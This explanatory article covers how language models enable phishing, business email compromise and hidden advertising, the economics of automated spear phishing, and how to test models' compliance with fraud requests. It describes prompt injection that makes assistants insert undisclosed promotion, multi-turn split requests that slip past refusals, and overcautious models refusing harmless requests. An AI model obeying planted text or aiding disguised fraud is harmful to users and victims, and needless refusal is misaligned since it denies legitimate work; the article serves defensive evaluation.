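# Automated phishing, deception and unauthorised advertising by language models, and how to test for them

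## What the threats are and why ordinary safety tests miss them

Phishing is fraud in which a message impersonates a trusted sender to get the recipient to click, log in, pay or reveal something. For most of its history, attackers had to choose between a generic message that took little effort and a personal one that took time to research and write. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have weakened that trade-off. An attacker can now use one to look someone up and write to them individually for a few cents, and a seller can use one in the same way to flood people with advertising or disguise it.

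Companies that build or buy these models usually test for such misuse by asking a model for something harmful and recording whether it refuses. These tests are useful, but they cover less of the problem than they seem to.

### The kinds of message

Official definitions of phishing differ. NIST, the US standards agency, lists several in its glossary. One requires a fake website, while another covers any computer-based trick for getting personal information. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, includes texts and phone calls, but only where the sender poses as a legitimate company and wants personal, financial or login details. The broader definition above also includes requests for payment, so it suits an evaluation better, because the same model can write either kind of message.

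In generic phishing, the attacker sends the same message to many people. A bookkeeper at a building firm, for example, might get a parcel notice that also went to 50,000 other inboxes, with a link to a fake courier page. In spear phishing, the attacker writes for one recipient using facts about that person, so the bookkeeper's message might mention the trade fair she attended last week and appear to come from its organiser. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If that is even roughly right, making messages easier to personalise matters much more than making text easier to produce.

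Business email compromise is fraud in which someone poses as a colleague, manager or supplier by email to ask for a payment or data. For example, a bookkeeper might get an email that appears to come from the director, saying that a regular supplier has changed banks. The email needs no link or attachment, so a scanner that looks for malicious links finds nothing.

Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging. It can be honest, such as an offer of office chairs sent to a million people who never asked for it. Deceptive advertising misleads people about a product or hides the fact that it is advertising, as when a seller posts fake customer reviews. Unauthorised advertising has two senses. In the older sense, a seller sends promotion without the consent that law or a platform requires, for example by texting everyone on a leaked customer list. Rules on consent differ between countries, so the same text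 can be lawful in one and unauthorised in another. In the newer sense, an AI system's answers contain promotion without the knowledge of its user or operator. For example, a bookkeeper asks her firm's AI assistant to compare accounting programs, and the answer favours one because its maker hid instructions to do so on a web page.

These categories overlap, and how an agency sorts them changes which one looks worst. The FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type. In 2025 it recorded 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing, with losses of $216 million, and 24,768 of business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion. The average loss was about $1,100 per phishing or spoofing complaint and $123,000 per business email compromise complaint. Testers who rank threats by the number of messages will therefore test for different things than those who rank them by money lost.

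### The stages of a campaign

A fraud campaign has roughly six stages: finding targets, gathering facts about them, writing messages, sending them, replying to those who answer, and collecting the money. Language models have come to be used more in some of these stages than in others.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, built a tool that automates much of a phishing campaign. It collects targets, profiles them from public sources, writes the emails, sends them in batches, and revises its approach based on who clicked. For profiling, the tool used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, with web search and browsing. It usually stopped after two to five sources and produced an accurate profile in 88% of cases. The researchers define a "fully automated" campaign as one that AI models generate, execute and adapt without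 human intervention. Their trial fell somewhat short of that definition, because human experts had written the prompt templates and participants were easy to identify, having signed up through flyers and mailing lists and stated their affiliation and field of work.

A language model adds most to gathering facts and writing, and probably least to finding targets, since staff directories and stolen lists already supply them. Sending depends on things outside the model, such as domains, hosting and accounts that mail providers trust, and researchers tend to leave it out. *PhishGen* (2026), a study of whether models can build working phishing websites, covers both the visible page and the code that passes on stolen passwords, but excludes hosting, domain registration and evading takedown.

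Most trials also stop when the target clicks a link, before any reply, so they don't test the conversation that many frauds depend on. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies of phishing by language models, describes voice systems that answer a victim in real time, keep up a persona and deal with objections. In experiments with such systems, about half of the people called gave away sensitive information.

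Collecting the money has changed least. In March 2025, in one case from the FBI's report, a scammer posing as the title company, the firm handling the transfer of ownership, emailed an elderly Missouri resident who was buying a property, with instructions to wire over $1.3 million. The receiving account belonged to a victim of a different scam, who had been told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. In April a city government office in Oregon reported sending more than $6 million to the same account, and the bank could recall the wire because the FBI had already had the account frozen. A model can write the instructions to such a go-between, but banks and investigators can still stop the fraud at the account.

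INTERPOL (2026) goes further and states that "agentic" AI systems, which carry out many steps on their own, can plan and execute complete fraud campaigns, from reconnaissance to ransom demands. *2026* (2026), from the email-security company Proofpoint, describes the reality as "much sloppier" than the warnings about AI and email crime suggest. Both can be true, because INTERPOL's claim is about capability and not about how often criminals run campaigns this way. An evaluator should be clear about whether a test addresses capability or actual criminal use.

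### What a refusal test leaves out

In an ordinary refusal test, evaluators send the model a series of harmful requests and grade each reply. The result is a compliance rate, the share of requests for which the model gives usable help. Agreement alone doesn't count as compliance, because a model can agree to a request and then produce something useless to a criminal.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a threat. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that phishing emails "are just regular emails". A message about an urgent project deadline, with a link to click, is routine office mail unless the linked page is malicious, and whoever requests the email doesn't need to show the model that page. They argue that a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also block legitimate marketing.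 They expect developers who rely on refusal to miss some misuse and also to get false positives, which are legitimate messages or requests that a defence wrongly blocks or flags.

A reply essay, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but rejects the blanket conclusion, arguing that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model. That seems right for attackers who state their purpose outright. Some do, and a model that refuses them makes the work harder for the least skilled. A refusal test measures how a model responds to these attackers, but it shows little about how the model responds to anyone who describes the job as a reminder to staff.

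A grader who reads only the finished text has the same difficulty judging intent as the model does. Chen and colleagues note that the features researchers use to characterise machine-written phishing, such as style and persuasive technique, also appear in benign messages and do not directly show bad intent.

Chen and colleagues describe attackers who make detection harder by spreading a job over several exchanges. Each request reveals only part of the purpose, so checking any single exchange reveals little. Attackers barely need to disguise the fact-gathering stage. In the work of Heiding and colleagues, the models never refused a request to research a target. The researchers suspect that safeguards weaken when a model works as an agent with tools. A simpler possible explanation is that the request looks ordinary, because recruiters, journalists and sales staff routinely compile short background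 notes on named people. If so, better safeguards for agents would not help much with this step.

A compliance rate also doesn't account for how many messages a campaign needs, although one misleading email does little damage. Suppose a model gives usable help on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One success is enough for generic phishing, because the attacker sends the same text to everybody. In spear phishing each message is tailored, so targeting 10,000 people takes 10,000 usable replies, or about 200,000 requests at a 5% rate. The same compliance rate can therefore seriously hinder spear phishing while providing no useful protection against generic phishing.

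Those 200,000 requests would also be easy to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is much easier to spot misuse afterwards, from the hundreds of queries an account may have made, than to judge each query as it arrives. A test that grades replies one at a time cannot show whether a provider would notice the misuse.

### Three routes to the same harm

So far, the criminal has been the one prompting the model. A phishing link can reach the bookkeeper through a language model in two other ways, neither of which involves a harmful request that the model could refuse.

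In misuse, the model's user wants the harm and asks the model to help with it. It is also misuse when an operator instructs an assistant to include paid recommendations in its answers without disclosing them, because the party in control of the model gives the instruction.

In hijacking, the user is honest, but a third party has planted text in a web page, email or document that the model reads, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction. This is called prompt injection. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Kleinberg, Mozes and colleagues, 2023), an early survey, classes it as a vulnerability rather than a threat such as phishing text. A vulnerability here is a flaw in protective measures that can bring back a threat they were meant to stop.

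A model can also err without anyone instructing it to do harm. The AI security company Alice sent emails with a forged sender to assistants that summarise a user's mail. It found, across several models, that the assistants took the emails at face value and did not check the technical headers that would have exposed the forgery. A criminal using this method only has to deceive the assistant, much as he would a person. In other cases there may be no criminal, as when a model invents a login address for a bank.

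How often a model errs depends heavily on its setup. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface (2026)* tests email agents under different system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. When researchers optimised valid instructions to cause failure, agents missed more than 97% of phishing emails. The paper compares this with rates of roughly 9% to 20% for people in controlled simulations. The comparison is harsh because it sets a deliberately bad configuration against ordinary staff, but it shows that a result attributed to the model may be due to one paragraph of instructions.

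Each route needs its own test material. For misuse, the evaluator varies the requests. For hijacking, the evaluator keeps the requests harmless and varies the planted text. For unprompted error, the requests and the text the model reads can both be ordinary, and the evaluator checks the answers for bad links, false reassurance or unrequested promotion.

### Four things to fix before testing

A threat model defines who the attacker is, what they can use, which route they take and what counts as success. Without one, two teams can test the same system and correctly report opposite results because they tested for different attacks.

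A test must first define the attacker's skill, money, time and access. *PhishGen* assumes an attacker with little programming background who may reword a request and try again but never edits the code by hand. This restriction lets the researchers attribute a success to the model and the prompting rather than to a skilled person's corrections. It also means that a failure in the test gives limited reassurance, because a criminal who can fix one broken line, or pay someone to fix it, faces a lower barrier than the one in the study.

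The risk also depends on which models this attacker can use. A developer can monitor a hosted model and suspend accounts, but anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it privately, where its developer can't monitor it. A low compliance rate on a hosted model therefore offers no protection against an attacker who doesn't need that model. The age of the tested models matters too. Heiding and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

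Studies most often blur distinctions when they describe an attack's outcome. Delivery, opening, clicking, entering a password and paying all come between a written message and a loss, and people drop out at every step. Chen and colleagues find that most studies judge whether a text resembles plausible phishing, while fewer measure clicks, disclosure or payment. *Engineered Persuasion (2026)* tests which workplace details make a message more believable. Its participants knew they were rating simulated phishing, and the paper states that it did not aim to estimate success in real operations. Such ratings can rank messages against each other but cannot show how many people would have clicked.

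Evaluators also need a baseline to compare the outcome with. Narayanan and Kapoor ask them to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what attackers could already do without it. A click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test message, means little without the click rate for an ordinary phishing email sent to the same people.

Czybik and colleagues sent test phishing messages to about 7,700 people at a German university as part of its security training. Their experiment is a good worked example because its threat model is unusually explicit.

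| Element | Specification | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider with a modest budget who starts from staff email addresses and uses only public web information | Insiders, and attackers who buy private data |
| Model | Open-weight models on the attacker's own machines | Refusals and monitoring by hosted services |
| Route | Misuse by the user | Hijacked assistants and unprompted errors |
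| Outcome | Click rate, compared with generic phishing and with spear phishing by human writers | Stolen passwords and lost money |

Anyone reusing this specification should also state whether the click rate is a share of messages sent or of messages delivered. If a filter stops half the emails, the rate per message delivered is twice the rate per message sent. The write-up should include the right-hand column too, since readers will otherwise assume that the result covers what is in it.

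### When the attacker pushes back

A specification can still describe a passive opponent, one who sends a message and accepts the result. Robustness evaluation tests whether a model or defence still behaves as intended when someone is trying to make it fail. The idea predates chatbots. Kleinberg and colleagues trace it to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that preserve its meaning for a person but change how a machine classifies it. Researchers first found them in image recognition, where changing pixels too slightly for anyone to notice could make a system mislabel a picture.

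*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models (2025)* applies this to email. Its framework alters phishing messages in several ways, such as reordering paragraphs, changing the context, imitating an authority, translating the text, and inserting instructions aimed at the detector, then checks whether models acting as detectors still classify them correctly. A detector can do well on the original messages and badly on the variants, so the framework measures the drop in performance between the two.

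A prepared list of alterations is still a fixed test, though, whereas an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Criminals can now buy tools that do this. Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, reports on a toolkit that tries emails against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they get through. Researchers have repeatedly declared defences sound after testing them only against attackers who do not adapt. A score from a fixed set is best read as an upper limit on how well the defence will do against a persistent attacker.

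Such scores mean little without the false positive rate. A model that refuses everything has a compliance rate of zero, and a filter that blocks all mail catches every phishing email. Even a low false positive rate blocks many genuine messages, because legitimate mail is so much more common than phishing. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day, 100 of them phishing. A filter that catches 97% of the phishing and wrongly flags 1% of the rest stops 97 attacks but also holds back 999 genuine messages, about ten for every attack. Staff who routinely release genuine messages from quarantine will soon release a phishing email by mistake.

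## What automation does to an attacker's costs and profits

Cutting the cost of writing a phishing email from $3.50 to three cents lets an attacker write to almost anyone instead of having to choose targets carefully. It is harder to work out how much more money the cheaper emails bring in, because writing them is only one of the costs of a fraud and not every click leads to a theft. People often quote two published figures, 4.5 times and "up to 50 times" more profit. Both are based on real data, but neither supports the general claim people use it for.

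### Profit per message

The expected profit from one message is:

profit = d × c × q × m − k − F/N

Here d is the chance that the message arrives, c the chance that someone who receives it clicks, q the chance that a click becomes a loss, and m the sum the attacker takes. k is the cost of writing and sending one message, and F is the fixed cost, such as building the software, which the attacker spreads over N messages.

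Suppose 95% of messages arrive, 10% of recipients click, 2% of clicks lead to a loss and the average loss is $500. Each message brings in an average of 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.02 × $500, or 95 cents. If a message costs five cents to write and send, the attacker makes 90 cents, and a tool that cost $9,000 to build pays for itself after 10,000 messages.

The first four terms multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the revenue. Lowering k saves at most what the attacker was spending. In this example, text that cost nothing would add five cents to a profit of 90. Automation therefore changes most for attackers who paid a lot per message, namely those who wrote to people individually.

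Trials usually measure c and k but rarely q or m, because it would be unethical to steal from participants. Any estimate of profit therefore has to take q and m from other sources.

### What a click costs

The German university trial compared the costs and click rates of handwritten and automated spear phishing emails in the same setting. Czybik and colleagues had a senior researcher write to 100 staff by hand, with five minutes to research each person and two to write the email. Of the people who received these emails, 24.2% clicked. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, each email cost $3.50, or about $14.50 per click. The automated emails cost about $0.03 each, and 10.0% of the people they were sent to clicked, so each click cost about $0.30.

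| Method | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, at $30 an hour | $3.50 | 24.2% of delivered | about $14.50 |
| By hand, at $2.25 an hour | $0.26 | 24.2% of delivered | about $1.08 |
| Automated | $0.03 | 10.0% of sent | about $0.30 |

Whether we count emails sent or delivered hardly matters here, because 99 of the 100 handwritten emails and 96% of the automated ones arrived. The saving depends heavily on the wage. At $30 an hour, automation cuts the cost of a click by a factor of nearly 50, but at $2.25, a rough global average for hourly pay, the factor is less than four. Some fraud gangs pay even less, since they run scam centres with trafficked workers. Anyone who quotes a saving from automation should therefore say whose labour it replaces.

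Most of the labour is research, which took the human author five of the seven minutes. In the automated workflow, pulling facts from web pages and turning them into profiles took about 30 of the 50 hours of computing, while composing the emails took 11. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves on four targets and needed over 23 minutes per target for research and 10 for writing. An attacker can keep the research short, though. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) found that 10 to 15 public social media posts gave a model enough context for a tailored message. If testers give the model a finished profile and ask only for the email, they leave out most of the work that the model would save an attacker.

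Czybik and colleagues give two figures for the cost of their emails. The lower one is easier to check because it is itemised. They spent $20 on web searches and an estimated $100 on about 50 hours of a rented graphics processor at $2 an hour. The total is $120 for 4,010 emails, or just under three cents each. Elsewhere they put the budget for emailing 3,310 people at $150, or about 4.5 cents each.

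Part of the gap comes from which emails are counted. The workflow produced an email for all 4,010 people with public information, but 100 got a handwritten email instead and 600 got a generic one. Dividing the $120 by the 3,310 workflow emails that were sent gives 3.6 cents each. The paper does not itemise the other $30. At 4.5 cents per email, a click costs about $0.45, which is still very cheap.

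Neither price includes the time spent building the workflow. The prices also exclude the cost of getting past a spam filter, because the university had put the sending server on its filter's list of approved senders. Each price is best read as the cost of producing a personalised email, before the cost of delivering it.

### When personalising pays

An attacker can also send everyone the same email, which costs almost nothing per copy. In the trial, 4.1% of recipients clicked on the handwritten generic email. Personalising raised the click rate by 5.9 percentage points for three cents an email, so each extra click cost $0.51. This is the figure to compare with the value of a click, because the $0.30 average also counts people who would have clicked on the generic email.

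Even $0.51 per extra click is a little low, because the personalised emails went only to staff with public information about them, while the generic ones went mostly to staff with none. Among staff with public information, 4.7% clicked in the handwritten generic email and 6.0% in a generic email written by a model. Compared with those rates, each extra click from personalising costs $0.57 and $0.75 respectively. These figures are rough, because each comparison group had only 300 people.

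The value of a click depends on how much a successful phish brings in and what share of clicks succeed, neither of which trials measure. Heiding and colleagues assume $136 per successful phish and a success rate between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks, with 2.35% as the middle case. A click is then worth $0.82 at the lowest rate, $3.20 in the middle case and $10.74 at the highest. Automated personalisation is profitable at all three values, though only just at the lowest, while writing by hand at $30 an hour is not profitable at any of them.

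Writing phishing emails by hand still makes sense for valuable targets. In the trial, handwritten emails had a click rate 14.2 percentage points higher than automated ones and cost $3.47 more each, or about $24 for each extra click. If 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful attack, the extra cost is worthwhile when the victim stands to lose more than about $1,000. The average loss in business email compromise complaints to the FBI is far higher, so criminals who target company payments have little reason to save on labour until models write as well as their best human writers.

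*Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) draws on an older distinction between scalable attacks, which cost little more for each extra target, and non-scalable attacks, which take effort for every target. Because wealth is concentrated, attackers who must put effort into each target go after the richest people and leave everyone else alone. Hazell argues that language models, by making personalisation cheaper, could make it worthwhile to attack many more people individually.

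To show that the costs were low enough, Hazell collected the Wikipedia pages of British Members of Parliament elected in 2019, used GPT-3.5 to turn them into short biographies, and generated emails to more than 600 of the members. Each email cost a fraction of a cent. Hazell estimated that Claude could generate 1,000 emails for $10 in under two hours. Hazell didn't send the emails, so the study gives a value for k but not for c.

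At the university's click rates, and if 2.35% of clicks succeed, a handwritten email with labour at $30 an hour breaks even when the victim can lose about $615. An automated email breaks even at about $13, or about $22 if the attacker's alternative is a generic email. Millions of people could lose an amount between those sums and $615, and until recently it was unprofitable to research them individually.

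### Where "up to 50 times" comes from

Heiding and colleagues use a similar model but calculate profit per hour of the attacker's time, and they subtract what the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job. (Their printed cost formula subtracts the cash cost of an email where it should add it. Their results are calculated correctly.)

The click rates come from their own trial with 101 volunteers, in which the experts' emails and the fully automated ones both reached 54%. They had to find most of the other inputs elsewhere:

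- The payoff of $136 is an industry estimate, the same for every method.
- The conversion rates come from marketing, because the researchers found no credible figures for phishing. The median across industries is 2.35%, with real estate lowest at 0.6% and food and drink highest at 7.9%.
- An hour of the attacker's time is worth $34.55 in the United States or $2.25 "abroad", the global average.
- An expert's email takes 30 minutes, a generic one 15 and an automated one a single minute.
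- Every email costs one cent for domain names, and an automated one costs four cents more for the model.

At the highest conversion rate and the lower wage, an automated email brings in $5.78 (0.538 × 0.079 × $136). At one email a minute, the attacker clears about $342 an hour after costs and the forgone wage. An expert's email brings in slightly more, but at two emails an hour the profit is only $9.40 an hour, so automation is 36 times as profitable. At the middle conversion rate, the hourly profit is $98.00 with automation and $1.20 with an expert, a ratio of about 82.

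Neither ratio is 50, and the paper does not derive that number. It was probably carried over from an earlier version. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) used the average Russian wage of $5.47 instead of the global average. That gave $338.60 an hour against $6.10, a ratio of about 55, in the only scenario where the expert made any profit.

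A ratio like this is unreliable anyway, because subtracting the forgone wage leaves the expert with a profit close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any result. Without that subtraction, the ratio stays just under 30 at all three conversion rates. The click rates are almost the same, so the ratio is roughly 30 minutes divided by one minute.

The result depends on counting those 30 minutes of expert time for each recipient. But the experts in the trial wrote a single email, offering a place on a cross-disciplinary research project, and sent it to their whole group with each recipient's name added. Spread over the 24 people in the results, half an hour comes to 75 seconds each, and the expert's hourly profit rises from $9.40 to about $277. Automation would then be 1.2 times as profitable as the expert's work, instead of 36 times.

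The researchers reasonably reply that one email could not suit a large and varied group. Writing to each person separately took them about 34 minutes. But the 54% click rate and the 30 minutes of work come from different kinds of email, so nobody knows what click rate a fully personal expert email would have reached in this trial. The model also assumes 15 minutes of work for every copy of the generic email, although real senders write such a message once and send it to thousands. That assumption is why generic phishing loses money in nearly every scenario.

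Heiding and colleagues estimate the fixed cost of building their tool at $16,120, based on 260 hours of a machine learning engineer's time at $62 an hour. Their break-even points assume that 54% of people click, which was the rate among volunteers who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The right-hand column below shows the break-even points with the 10% rate from the university trial and all other inputs unchanged.

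| Clicks that become a loss | Emails to break even at 54% clicks | Emails to break even at 10% clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 16,000 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 70,000 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | never |

In the bottom right case, the attacker loses about half a cent per email, so sending more emails increases the total loss. A campaign of 70,000 personalised emails is possible but a much bigger undertaking than one of 10,000.

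Breaking even is also different from being more profitable than a human expert. The paper's estimate is that automation overtakes experts at around 5,000 people, but its own inputs don't seem to produce that figure. At a wage of $2.25 an hour, automation saves about $1.05 an email, so it takes more than 15,000 emails to recover $16,120. With the Russian wage from the earlier version, the figure is about 6,200, and with the American wage it is under 1,000. As with the cost of a click, automation is harder to justify when labour is cheaper.

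One result holds up fairly well. Having people check and improve the automated emails raised the click rate only from 54% to 56%, but it took over three minutes more per email and, at the middle conversion rate, cut hourly profit from $98.00 to $39.70. If that is typical, attackers working at scale will leave people out of the writing, so an evaluation should test what a model produces without expert correction.

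### What INTERPOL's figure compares

In March 2026 INTERPOL announced that AI-enhanced fraud "is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". INTERPOL's underlying report, *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), calls the figure an estimate and credits it in a footnote to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports a Chainalysis finding that cryptocurrency scam operations with a payment link to an AI vendor took in $3.2 million each, against $719,000 for those without one. That is about 4.5 times as much revenue, but the comparison leaves out costs, so it doesn't show the difference in profit. If both kinds of operation cost $500,000 to run, the AI-linked ones would make about 12 times as much profit. If the AI-linked ones were just bigger and spent 4.5 times as much,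 they would make 4.5 times as much profit, and the AI tools might have contributed nothing.

That possibility is hard to rule out because of how Chainalysis formed the groups. Investment Executive reports that it started from known scammers who had bought AI tools with blockchain payments. A gang with money to spend on such tools may well have been larger already. The other group probably includes gangs that use AI too, through an ordinary subscription or a free open-weight model, since neither leaves a payment that Chainalysis could match to an AI vendor. The tools also include deepfake and face-swapping software, so the figure isn't specific to language models.

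The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that the AI-linked operations made 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the others. The article concludes that they reached more people and converted more of them. The figures fit wider reach better than higher conversion. The AI-linked operations made nine times as many transfers but only 4.5 times the revenue, so each transfer brought in about half as much, assuming that both kinds of operation ran for similar lengths of time. Nobody can calculate a conversion rate without knowing how many people the scammers contacted.

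A better comparison would follow the same gangs before and after they bought the tools. Until someone publishes one, the 4.5 figure is evidence that successful crypto scammers buy AI tools, but only weak evidence of how much the tools earn them. A cost model for phishing shouldn't use it as a measure of extra profit.

### When text is not the bottleneck

The model so far treats a successful click as income for the attacker. In practice, someone has to use the stolen password, get past the bank's checks and move the funds before anyone freezes them. Heiding and colleagues leave out the time this takes and say that their profit estimates are probably too high as a result. This omission affects the comparison between methods even more than it affects the totals.

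In the scenario where automation earned 36 times as much per hour as an expert, the automated attacker sends 60 emails and makes about 2.6 thefts an hour. If each theft then takes an hour of work to turn into money, one hour of emailing creates 2.6 hours of other work. The expert has fewer than one success in ten hours, so the same task adds less than an hour to those ten. Automation's advantage falls from 36 times to about 11. If each theft takes ten hours, as a fraud with a long conversation easily could, the advantage drops below three.

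The same reasoning limits how far down the wealth scale attackers can go. If collecting from each victim takes $30 of someone's time, an automated email breaks even when the victim has $43 to lose, rather than $13. Making the email free would lower that only to $30. Hazell's argument still holds, but the cost of collecting protects people with less than $30 to lose, however cheap the text becomes.

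A lot of work can follow the theft of a password, and in one case described by INTERPOL, a model that writes better emails would have helped with very little of it. Members of a South American gang used stolen personal and banking data to move victims' phone numbers to their own devices and intercept security codes. They changed delivery addresses and ordered new credit cards, and a technician forged fingerprints with laser equipment. Shopkeepers then bought goods on the cards to launder the money.

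Cashing out can also limit the total. Suppose a gang's bank accounts can move $200,000 a month before the banks shut them down. Once its thefts reach that sum, extra clicks bring in no more money, although the gang can use them to pick richer victims. A gang can raise this limit by buying laundering services from other criminals. INTERPOL describes marketplaces that offer phishing tools, chatbots for grooming victims and help with cashing out in one place. The fees for this help therefore appear in the model as a lower m instead of a hard limit.

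In scams that depend on conversation, the number of staff used to limit how many victims a network could handle at once. As The Next Web points out, someone trained had to talk to each victim in the right language, often for weeks. The article argues that generative tools have removed this limit. If so, models add most to profits by handling the conversation. But the limit remains for some networks, as INTERPOL still finds scam centres spreading to new regions, with hundreds of thousands of people working in them, many against their will. Perhaps the change is recent, or forced labour is so cheap that gangs see no need to replace it.

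The model of Heiding and colleagues counts the price of the domains used to send phishing emails, but not the work of preparing them. Its cost of one cent per email assumes that an attacker buys a new $1 domain for every 100 emails, because filters start to flag a domain at about that volume. That threshold is a rule of thumb from advice to marketers. Breaking even at the lowest conversion rate would take about 460 domains. They are cheap to buy, but each needs setting up and a period of normal-looking use before mail providers trust it. For their own trial, the researchers did this by emailing their own accounts, replying to the messages and starring them, and they sent the real emails in batches of ten.

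Victims' limited attention also restricts an attacker's profits. Sending someone ten emails does not give the attacker ten independent chances, and a list of targets eventually runs out. In the university trial, only 52% of staff had any public information to personalise with, so this kind of spear phishing could not have reached almost half of them, even if the text had been free. Cheaper text also makes it easier for new attackers to start, but they all compete for the same clicks. If many of them send personalised emails, people will probably grow warier of messages that mention their work, and c will fall for every attacker. Heiding and colleagues accept that the large profits may last only until people adapt. They also cite a 2016 simulation by Konradt and colleagues, which found phishing so unprofitable in general that only strongly risk-seeking people would take it up.

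## Testing whether a model will help with fraud

The three-cent emails in the German university trial came from open-weight models, so no provider could stop them. Anyone who uses a hosted chatbot for fraud first has to get it to comply. Published tests report anything from near-total refusal to near-total compliance. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but a lot of it comes from what the testers asked, what they counted as help and how many times they tried.

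### What to ask

A good test set has four groups of requests, and the tester reports a separate rate for each. The set needs both blatant and disguised requests, because a model can get a perfect score on blatant ones by refusing any request that contains the word "phishing", and disguised ones alone can't show whether the model stops careless criminals.

| Group | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
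| Plainly fraudulent | A fake bank notice, with the aim of stealing logins stated | Decline |
| Ambiguous | An urgent payment reminder from a manager, with no purpose given | Debatable, so the tester decides in advance |
| Legitimate look-alike | A sales email to a named buyer, or a staff lesson on spotting fake invoices | Help |
| Split into parts | A fraud spread over many requests, each ordinary by itself | Notice the pattern before the fraud is complete |

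People disagree about how a model should answer ambiguous requests, so testers should decide the right answer to each request before they see any replies. Two people can label each request separately and drop the ones they can't agree on. It also helps to write requests in pairs, such as the same charity appeal requested once for an honest purpose and once with a stated plan to keep the money. A model that refuses both is reacting to the topic rather than the fraud.

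Split tasks take the most work to build. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set built at the UK government's AI Security Institute, with advice from police and policy officials, covering romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. Each conversation has 12 prompts, two for each of six stages: planning, gathering intelligence, faking identities or documents, engaging the victim, evading detection and scaling up. The researchers wrote versions for three kinds of criminal, from a lone amateur to an organised group, and worded each version twice, once stating the criminal aim and once giving a legitimate-sounding purpose. They ran the resulting 216 prompts on 14 models under various settings.

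The legitimate-sounding prompts scored an average of 0.86 points higher on a six-point scale of usable help. The researchers attribute this to splitting the task into parts, but they split it in both versions, so the comparison measures the effect of the stated purpose. To measure the effect of splitting, a tester would also need to request the whole fraud at once.

Mai and colleagues also fixed all their prompts in advance. This makes the models easier to compare, but a real criminal would adapt to the model's replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a more flexible method. Another Claude model plays the user, following an expert's description of that user's aims and tactics, and steers the conversation towards harm. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (November 2026) goes further by having models play both sides of a marketplace scam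 in which the victim pays up front.

In long conversations, the tester should record when the model stops helping as well as whether it does, because a model that refuses only the last of 12 requests has already helped with the other 11. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 tended to ask early on what the requested item was for, while its predecessor more often helped step by step until something clearly harmful came up.

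### What counts as help

Many tests sort replies into refusals and everything else. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) instead sorts them into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. A model that answers a fraudulent request by explaining how to recognise the scam has complied safely, but a test with only two categories could easily count that as a failure.

The three labels also let testers count false refusals as well as harmful help. On one benchmark in that study, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests, while Baichuan2-7B refused 5.6%. Airavata-7B gave harmful help on 11.7% of the harmful requests and Baichuan2-7B on 13.5%, a difference well within the margin of error, so Airavata-7B was not measurably safer despite refusing far more harmless requests. The benchmark covers toxic content in general, but the same thing could easily happen with fraud, where an overcautious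 model might refuse legitimate marketing requests.

Unsafe compliance can range from a vague paragraph to a finished scam, so testers need a scale to grade replies. Mai and colleagues used one where 1 is a refusal, 2 is generic information, 3 is a draft that needs work, and 4 is material ready for immediate use. Levels 5 and 6 are for tools that carry out tasks themselves. Overall, 88.5% of replies scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more.

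The researchers call this limited assistance. That seems fair for the average reply, but a criminal keeps the best reply and discards the rest. If the 5.6% of replies that were ready to use had been spread evenly, about half of the 12-prompt conversations would have contained at least one (1 − 0.944¹²). The true share is probably lower, because some models and wordings produced far more of these replies than others. A tester should count the conversations with at least one ready-to-use reply and report that share.

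Grading errors also matter more when successes are rare. Mai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the replies. Its agreement with human experts on usable help was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 between the experts. A grader that wrongly passed 3% of the useless replies would account for half of that 5.6%. People should therefore check every high-scoring reply and a sample of the low-scoring ones.

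Testers should also ignore the model's tone. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, counted a phishing email as compliance even if the model labelled it "for educational purposes only". Refusals can also contain harmful information. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the model once refused to help with coordinated fake posting, but explained its refusal in enough detail to help the user anticipate how platforms detect such posts.

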